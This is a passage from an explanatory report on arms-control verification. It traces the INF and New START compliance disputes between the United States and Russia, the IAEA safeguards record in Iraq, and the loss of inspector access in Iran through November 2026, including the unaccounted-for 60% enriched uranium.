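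The American public case was also weak, because for years the State Department's annual reports did not identify the missile or present the evidence. The United States said it had given Russia much more in private, including the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved. Coats believed Russia kept asking for details to find out how the United States had detected the tests.

In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia said it had no intention of letting American inspectors look at the 9M729 missile. According to press reports, at talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to the forbidden range, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and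 said that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range. American and NATO officials did not attend. They called the event a publicity exercise and said that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew.

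### Launchers in Romania

Russia made three counter-charges, and the most serious concerned an American missile-defence site in Romania that became operational in May 2016. The site fires interceptors from a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that putting the Mk-41 on land created a launcher for banned missiles.

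The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording. The treaty banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Tomahawk was a sea-launched missile that nobody had fired from the Romanian site. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the definitions are circular. A missile counts as ground-launched once it has flown from a ground launcher, and a launcher counts as a launcher of such missiles once it has fired one. A country could therefore have installed launchers able to fire Tomahawks without violating the text until it fired one from them.

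The factual dispute was over whether the land version could fire a Tomahawk. American officials said that it shared some structural parts with the ship version but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to do so. Such differences would not be visible from the outside. Some earlier agreements required systems with different purposes to look different in ways related to their function, but the INF Treaty did not.

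Russia also said that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return and can be reused. That distinction is sensible, but the 1987 definition does not state it. The third charge concerned rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. The treaty appears to have allowed these rockets because they had never carried weapons.

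### Could inspectors have settled either charge?

Extending the old inspections would probably not have been enough. The team at Votkinsk watched a plant that assembled ballistic missiles, but the Novator design bureau developed the 9M729. The United States also kept the right to monitor the Votkinsk gate under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, until it expired in December 2009. According to Coats, the 9M729 was already flying by then.

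A right to examine any new cruise missile at its base would have been more useful. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out. Fuel capacity and weight are better evidence of that distance than a single flight, in which the missile can turn, change altitude or stop short. Inspectors who could open a 9M729 and measure its tanks could have tested Russia's claim that the extra length held a bigger warhead. They would also have learned a good deal about a new weapon, but negotiators had solved a similar problem at Votkinsk by limiting what the machine could image.

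Inspections would have settled less at the US site in Romania. In *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty*, written while the treaty was in force, Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, proposed that Russian experts visit the site, periodically if necessary, and have some launchers opened. The visits would have shown which missiles were in those launchers that day, but not whether the United States could install different software and load Tomahawks a month later. A visible, hard-to-reverse change to the launchers might have answered the Russian complaint better.

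By January 2019 neither government was looking very hard for an answer. The United States was demanding that Russia destroy the missile, and President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Russia had been uncomfortable with the treaty for years because it barred Russia from building missiles that China, Iran, Pakistan and others could build. Russia could have withdrawn openly, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty, but Coats thought it preferred to build the missile while the United States remained bound.

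The United States and Russia suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned, without inspections to verify it, and dropped it on 4 August 2025. *The Moratorium That Was None*, a technical analysis of Russia's 9M729 missile, finds strong signs that the missile's range is well above the treaty's limit. If so, Russia was already violating the moratorium when it declared it.

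### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty did not cover. From February 2018 each side could have no more than:

- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead however many it could carry;
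- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

The third limit made it harder to keep a large reserve of empty launchers and fill them quickly.

Twice a year each side gave the other its totals, including the number of warheads on missiles at each base. Between these reports, each side notified the other when a missile or launcher changed location or status, for instance when a missile went into storage or a submarine unloaded its missiles for long-term maintenance. Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier. The inspection annex, published by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI, required the host to repeat a deployed missile's identifier on or near its launcher and let inspectors read it. If the records placed that identifier at another base, the host would need to explain the discrepancy.

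Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed weapons, and the rest were at sites holding only non-deployed weapons. A warhead count at a missile base went as follows.

1. The inspecting party named the base, and the host had up to 24 hours to get it ready.
2. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles were on every deployed missile there. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.
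3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host gave them a view of the missile's front end, where it could put covers over the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, and they counted.
5. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

The host had to declare a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. That made a false declaration risky, but ten missiles a year is a small sample. In September 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). If a fifth of the missiles had carried more warheads than declared, a year's ten random checks would have had about an 89% chance of finding one. If only 1% had, the chance would have been about 10%. The inspections were therefore good at deterring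 a large violation but would probably have missed a handful of extra warheads.

### Critics of the inspections

Some American conservatives thought from the start that the regime was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) compared it with START I and found much missing:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors at mobile-missile factories | Yes | No |
| Types of inspection | 12 | 2 |
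| Inspections a year | At least 28, by a Russian general's count | 18 |
| Host's time to prepare | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Flight-test data (telemetry) | From every test, with few exceptions | From at most 5 tests a year |
| Size of mobile-missile bases | Limited | Unlimited |

The critics worried most about mobile missiles. Monitors at the factory gate had given the United States an exact count of those leaving, and without that count it would be harder to notice missiles hidden in the forests. The critics also feared that Russia could call a base a maintenance facility, where inspectors had no right to count warheads, and complained that the treaty did not limit the size of warhead covers. The State Department had found under START I that some Russian covers were too large for a proper count. Paula DeSutter, who had led verification at the State Department under George W. Bush, rated New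 START's verifiability as "very, very low", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023).

The treaty's supporters could answer that its inspectors checked something more precise. START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than that. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Matthew Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025) calls the regime "extensive" and stresses how its data exchanges, notifications, inspections and protection for satellites worked together. In its report on 2022, the State Department still valued the treaty for insight into Russian forces that the United States would not otherwise have had.

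The critics were right about what was lost, particularly at the factories. The State Department's public findings do not report the large hidden force they feared most, although those findings are weaker evidence for the years after inspections stopped. The regime failed because the host refused entry. More inspection rights would not have prevented that, but START I's factory counts and flight data would have left the United States with a better record to work from afterwards.

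### From a pause to a refusal

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for the five years it allowed. From mid-2021 they discussed restarting inspections but did not reach agreement.

In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia responded by forbidding all inspections. It complained that restarting them on American terms would create "unilateral advantages" for the United States, and it invoked a clause that let a party temporarily exempt certain facilities. As Korda recounts in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (2023), Russia applied this rarely used clause to every facility it had. The State Department objected that Russia had not cited specific conditions at any facility. Russia had used an exception meant for problems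 such as a closed road or a contaminated building to stop all inspections, without any change to the treaty's wording.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint committee, was the proper place to argue about this. It was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022. Russia called off the meeting the day before and later refused to reschedule it because of American support for Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association.

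Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. A week later, Russia stopped sending data and notifications. He said Russia would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms-control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. He also promised Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits.

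Like the CFE Treaty, New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. To justify suspending the treaty, Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said every missed report was a further violation.

The United States responded in kind, calling its steps lawful countermeasures. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its detailed data, though that spring it still published its totals of 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers overall. *New START data as of March 2023* (2023) lists Russia's figures as "Not provided". On 1 June 2023 the United States also began withholding notifications about its missiles and launchers. It withheld flight-test data and, according to NTI, denied Russia inspections of American bases.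 After that, both sides said they were respecting the limits, but neither gave the other the means to check.

### What the United States could still tell

A condition the Senate set in 2010 required the State Department to report every January on Russian compliance. In three successive reports, the department said that Russia was violating the verification rules, but its wording on Russia's compliance with the warhead limit changed.

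| Year covered | Judgement on Russia's 1,550 limit |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Could not determine compliance for the whole year. Russia was likely under the limit at the end of it. |
| 2023 | Could not verify compliance. Russia likely did not exceed the limit. |
| 2024 | Could not determine compliance. Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. |

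The first report added that any excess earlier in 2022 was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* quotes the second. The third, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), still expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. It called the possible small excess a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security.

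The judgement for 2023 reads as slightly firmer than the one for 2022, so confidence did not fall steadily. The reasons for the change in 2024 are in a classified annex. One explanation is that Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, was getting old and had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Such counts change a lot as missiles go in and out of maintenance, so a country that starts at 1,549 can exceed 1,550 without intending to. Between September 2013 and March 2014, before the limit applied, Russia's count rose from 1,400 to 1,512 without any real build-up.

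Satellites are of limited help in counting warheads, which sit hidden under a missile's nose cone. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After New START* judges that each side can probably check the limits of 700 and 800 from a distance, because silos, submarines and bombers are large. The United States could still learn something about warheads without inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials based their suspicion about 2024 on national technical means.

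The U.S. State Department acknowledged that renewed inspections would not have removed all the doubt, though it called the missing measures "uniquely valuable". A sample of ten counts a year would probably have missed a small excess. Much of the loss was in the declarations and notifications, from which American analysts had learned what the total was supposed to be and when it changed.

The National Institute for Public Policy called the reports' reassuring judgement for 2022 "little more than wishful thinking". *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (Dodge, 2025) argued that implausible confidence delayed a stronger response to Russia. These critics have a point that finding no violation means less once the means of detecting one are gone. But a few extra warheads beside some 1,550 would have given Russia very little advantage, and a larger build-up would have been harder to hide.

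### A promise without a treaty

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Axios, a news site, reported that the United States and Russia were close to an arrangement to keep observing its limits, while Trump wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, denied that there was even a "gentlemen's agreement", according to RFE/RL. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has said that Russia will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department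 Official*.

Some Americans favoured matching the promise. Johnson argued before the expiry that the United States should unilaterally keep the limits, continue publishing its totals and not interfere with Russian satellites. It should abandon this policy, he argued, only if Russia gained a significant military advantage. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned senators that if the United States started a race to add warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). But Republican leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in January that the treaty no longer advanced meaningful arms control with Russia (Mast 2026), and the administration did not want to limit American forces while China's were growing.

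Such a promise has some value, because either side can see new silos or submarines and respond. It is weakest on warheads, which both countries have room to add. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could in theory double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, but this would be slow and very expensive. More realistically, it could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Bombers on both sides could take on hundreds more within days or weeks. Without declarations, planners on each side have to guess how many warheads the other has added, and they tend to assume the worst.

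One proposal would replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means," in which each country would use satellites to count the other's launchers and bombers under rules agreed in advance. This is more plausible than sending teams to Russian bases during the war in Ukraine, but it would still have trouble counting warheads.

As of December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and neither side inspects the other's bases or has to share data on its own forces. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has also lapsed. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* points out that the State Department no longer has to report each year on Russian compliance with the treaty. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war survive, but they do not limit arsenals.

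In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In October Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported that the two governments were not negotiating and did not have even a tacit understanding. Washington wants China in any new agreement, and Moscow wants British and French weapons taken into account. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

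## Nuclear safeguards in Iraq and Iran

The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles under New START, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects the uranium and plutonium of countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed countries. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and signs an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspections, or "safeguards". Iran's agreement has been in force since May 1974.

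### Accounting for uranium

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either kind, so inspectors have to know how much uranium a country has, how enriched it is and where it is.

The host starts by reporting its stock. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes this inventory as an itemised list of the type, amount, form and location of all the nuclear material at a facility. Inspectors count the containers, weigh and sample some of them, and work out a material balance:

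M = B + I − O − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is the stock at the end. M, the material unaccounted for, is rarely exactly zero because scales have errors and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether M is larger than these causes can explain.

Inspectors also have to detect missing nuclear material in time. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) as a rough measure of the amount needed for a first bomb. According to its February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within one month.

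Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge between visits. If the seal on a cylinder is intact, last month's measurement still holds and inspectors don't have to open the cylinder again.

Uranium that the host never declared does not affect M, so a country can have perfect accounts and a bomb programme somewhere else.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq hid its work on uranium enrichment at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors checked the fuel of the site's research reactors and always found it there. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, which bend a beam of uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more tightly, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used this method in the Second World War but dropped it as inefficient,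 and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

Iraq was breaking its safeguards agreement by using uranium it should have declared. But inspectors normally went only to agreed points inside declared facilities and had no routine right to inspect neighboring buildings. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but only if it had a reason and could name a location.

By 1991 Iraq had also built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but it had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium by this method, none of it suitable for a bomb. The reactor fuel was a more immediate danger. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel that inspectors had been checking, and hoped to make one bomb before anyone could stop it. The inspectors visited only every six months, so they might not have noticed in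 time. American bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, the right to inspect anywhere in the country. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks driving away with parts of the enrichment equipment. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi officials held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from taking the documents. Even with the right to inspect anywhere, the inspectors relied on an Iraqi defector and American satellite imagery to know where to look.

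### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors responded to Iraq in two steps. The first, in 1992, changed when a country must submit the design of a new facility. The old rule normally required the design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the country decides to build.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It widens the declaration to cover uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already visiting, which would have let them into the rest of Tuwaitha.

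Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs to collect the dust left by uranium enrichment. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle too small to see. A host can hide a machine more easily than it can remove every particle the machine left behind. The host can still use managed access to protect commercial secrets.

Under the protocol, the IAEA can visit a location that the host has not declared only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and it still needs a lead. The protocol therefore raises the coverage factor, but not to 1.

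The Additional Protocol also lets the IAEA draw a broader conclusion. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran deal, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), distinguishes between verifying that nobody has diverted declared material and verifying that there is no undeclared material or activity. Ordinary accounting supports the first judgement, but the second needs something like the Additional Protocol.

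The IAEA's older right of special inspection proved weak. In 1992 laboratory samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT.

### The presidential sites

Inspectors in Iraq had destroyed most of the known weapons programmes by the mid-1990s, but they could not confirm that nothing was left. In late 1997 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM enter what it called presidential sites. The eight sites had more than a thousand buildings, including offices, guesthouses and storehouses as well as palaces. Exempting them all would have left Iraq plenty of room to hide documents or equipment.

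UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated a compromise under which Iraq would open the sites and diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The visits that spring found nothing of importance, but that result was weak evidence either way because Iraq had had months to empty the buildings. Later that year Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December.

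Saddam Hussein had reasons besides weapons to keep inspectors out of his palaces, as Coe and Vaynman argue. But inspectors could not have known at the time how much weight to give those reasons.

### The opposite mistake in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. Hans Blix led the chemical, biological and missile teams, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages that left many old questions unanswered. Iraq's records did not account for quantities of nerve agent, anthrax and munitions that it had made or could have made.

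American and British officials took the gaps in Iraq's accounts to mean that it was hiding weapons. Blix warned the Security Council against that inference in February 2003. He said a document suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and that the agent might exist, but the document did not prove that it did.

The inspectors could reach firmer conclusions about nuclear weapons. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, and the aluminium tubes that American officials had linked to centrifuges were more likely meant for rockets.

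In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the occupying governments, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons it did not want to declare, which accounted for much of the missing material. No inspectors were present and Iraq kept poor records, so twelve years later it could not prove the destruction, even when it wanted to.

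A missing record could mean that Iraq had hidden weapons or that it had destroyed them. Iraq's obstruction made hidden weapons more likely, but not nearly as likely as the governments believed. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to repeat that mistake. The inspectors did much better in 2002–03. They had made hundreds of visits without finding the weapons, and Hans Blix had asked for a few more months.

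### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran had also built nuclear facilities in secret. An opposition group exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another at Fordow, inside a mountain, in 2009. The IAEA and Western governments think Iran ran an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, but Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions.

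| Subject | Main limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | No uranium | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Redesign to make far less plutonium | Permanent change to the reactor |

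Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to follow modified Code 3.1. Other monitoring went beyond what the IAEA did elsewhere. Detectors on the pipes at Natanz measured the gas's enrichment continuously, so inspectors did not have to wait weeks for laboratory results to learn whether Iran had exceeded 3.67%.

The most ambitious part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered the supply chain. The IAEA would use cameras and seals to monitor the production of the main centrifuge parts for 20 years, and would track uranium from Iran's mills onward for 25 years. A special channel would approve Iran's imports of sensitive nuclear goods. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have needed uranium and centrifuges that the IAEA had not counted, and therefore a secret mill and a secret workshop to produce them. This raised the chance of detecting an undeclared site,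 even if inspectors did not know where it was.

The deal also set a deadline for disputes about access to undeclared places.

1. The IAEA explains its concern. If Iran's answer does not settle it, the agency requests access.
2. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the question.
3. If they fail, a commission of the deal's eight members has seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes are enough.
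4. Iran has three days to comply.

The United States, its three European allies and the EU had the five votes needed for a decision, so Iran could not block one even with Russian and Chinese help. Critics complained that 24 days gave Iran enough time to clean a building. The deal's supporters answered that traces of uranium are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a Tehran workshop for months while it renovated the building, and the swabs still picked up enriched uranium. That answer was good for enrichment but weaker for weapons design work that doesn't use uranium, such as computer modelling or tests with ordinary explosives, which Iran could have moved in a day.

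### How Iran reduced the inspectors' access

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The inspectors lost no access at first. After a year, Iran began openly exceeding the limits, by amounts the IAEA could still measure. Iran argued that the deal released it from its commitments if the other side stopped meeting its own.

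| Date | Event | What the IAEA lost |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on stock and enrichment | Little or nothing |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring | Short-notice visits, early notice of new plants, access to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2022 | Iran removes 27 cameras and other equipment | The remaining recordings of centrifuge production |
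| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Access to the enrichment plants and the enriched uranium |
| February 2026 | A new war begins | Access to the undamaged sites, except the Bushehr power plant |

The 2021 step followed an Iranian law that ordered the government to cut cooperation unless sanctions ended. Iran had passed the law after a leading nuclear scientist was assassinated. To limit the effect, Iran agreed to let cameras keep recording but kept the footage, promising to hand it over if the deal was revived. The IAEA could not check whether the cameras were still working. By September 2021, according to an IAEA statement quoted by Crisis Group, the agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined". The deal was not revived, and Iran removed the cameras the next summer after the IAEA's Board criticised it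 over another matter.

For years the IAEA asked Iran to explain uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement.

The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, but Israel started bombing on 13 June and the agency cancelled the visit. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, whether it contains nuclear material or whether it has ever operated. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the plant had come under attack, without giving details. Under modified Code 3.1, the agency would have received the plant's design when Iran decided to build it.

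The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Some inspections resumed. In September 2025, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed in Cairo on procedures for returning to every declared facility. The IAEA's Board then demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated. Inspectors had still visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once by late February 2026. The other was under construction and held no nuclear material.

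The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 ended those visits. In June, Trump and Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a condensed text of the agency's November report. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA expected inspections to resume. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over.

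In September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

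The IAEA issued its latest report on 13 November. Since the war began, its inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5% and was never the main concern.

### The missing 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Most of it was suitable only for reactor fuel, but 440.9 kilograms were enriched to up to 60%, a level no other country without nuclear weapons has produced. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched uranium. They estimated the other 8 kilograms from information Iran had provided earlier and the plants' operating records.

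At 60% enrichment, those 440.9 kilograms contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times the IAEA's 25-kilogram measure. Enriching the material to weapons grade would take little further work. By the standard enrichment formula, making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 units of work. Starting from 60%, it takes about two, if the leftover material is still 20% enriched.

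The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot estimate how many machines Iran now has. The lost production record matters because, by common estimates of their performance, fewer than 200 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in roughly a month, and they would fit in a small building.

In satellite images, the IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but it cannot tell what the vehicles carried. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% material remain at one site, according to the Straits Times report. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in late October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged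 facilities. The last two findings are somewhat reassuring, but neither rules out an undeclared plant.

### Why the accounts cannot simply restart

If Iran let inspectors in, they could weigh whatever uranium it showed them. That would give them a new figure for E, the stock at the end of the period, but they still would not know what had happened since June 2025.

Suppose Iran presented 400 kilograms of 60% uranium and said that the other 40.9 kilograms had escaped during the bombing. The missing material could contain up to 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly the amount that the IAEA associates with one bomb. Iran's explanation might be true, and inspectors could sample the rubble for the residue that uranium hexafluoride leaves when it reacts with moist air. But they couldn't recover and weigh all the material from a collapsed tunnel, and the error in estimating the loss could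 be larger than the amount they were looking for.

Inspectors could also compare the surviving cylinders with old records of their serial numbers, weight and contents, and examine Iran's operating logs. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA spent about two years reconstructing how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced. South Africa opened its records and sites and let inspectors talk to its staff, which allowed the IAEA to reach a satisfactory answer, though still with a margin of error.

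The record of Iran's centrifuges will be harder to rebuild than the record of its uranium. Inspectors could check a cylinder of uranium against its known weight, but the IAEA has no complete count of the centrifuges Iran made after 2021. Inspectors would have to estimate the number from purchase records, factory records and broken parts, and Iran or the bombing may have destroyed much of this evidence. As in Iraq after 1991, the host country might be unable to prove its account even if it were telling the truth.

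### "Not verified" is not "violated"

In November the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Arab News. The agency has not found that Iran took the uranium for a weapon, but it cannot rule that out.

The Board's June 2025 resolution found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. A separate paragraph found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The finding of non-compliance came before the bombing and does not depend on what happened to the 440.9 kilograms.

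Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, rejects the finding of non-compliance. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), he argues that such a finding needs credible evidence of a breach and that the IAEA has none. He says the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material.

A country can break a safeguards agreement without making a bomb, for instance by failing to report uranium, so the statement about diversion is accurate but does not rebut the charge. The Board also did not have to prove diversion, because Article 19 of Iran's agreement lets it act when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been none. Without this provision, a host could avoid any finding by refusing to let inspectors collect the evidence.

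By November, Iran had also failed to submit the reports its safeguards agreement requires on the damaged facilities and the material in them. The IAEA calls this a compliance issue, separate from any question about a nuclear weapon.

### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

Najafi told the Board in September that "Iran has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations", and said that the war had made them impossible to perform. Najafi cited two rules of treaty law, on impossibility of performance and on fundamental change of circumstances. Russia relied on the second when it suspended New START. Najafi also pointed out that the IAEA itself had stopped inspecting and withdrawn its staff because Iran was too dangerous for them.

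The IAEA replies that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the EU agrees. The law is less absolute than the agency's wording suggests, because the rules Najafi cited do exist. But the rule on impossibility concerns the disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to the treaty. The bombing may have made some tunnels impossible to enter for a time, but it did not stop Iran from writing a report, and the laboratories in Tehran that inspectors visited in 2025 were undamaged as of February. Iran's own law of July 2025 also makes it harder to argue that Iran has suspended nothing.

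Iran's better argument is about security. Lebanon24 reported that in a November statement to the IAEA's members, Iran asked whether the demand for immediate inspection of the bombed sites had any purpose except gathering intelligence for another attack. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi suggested that the demand was probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked.

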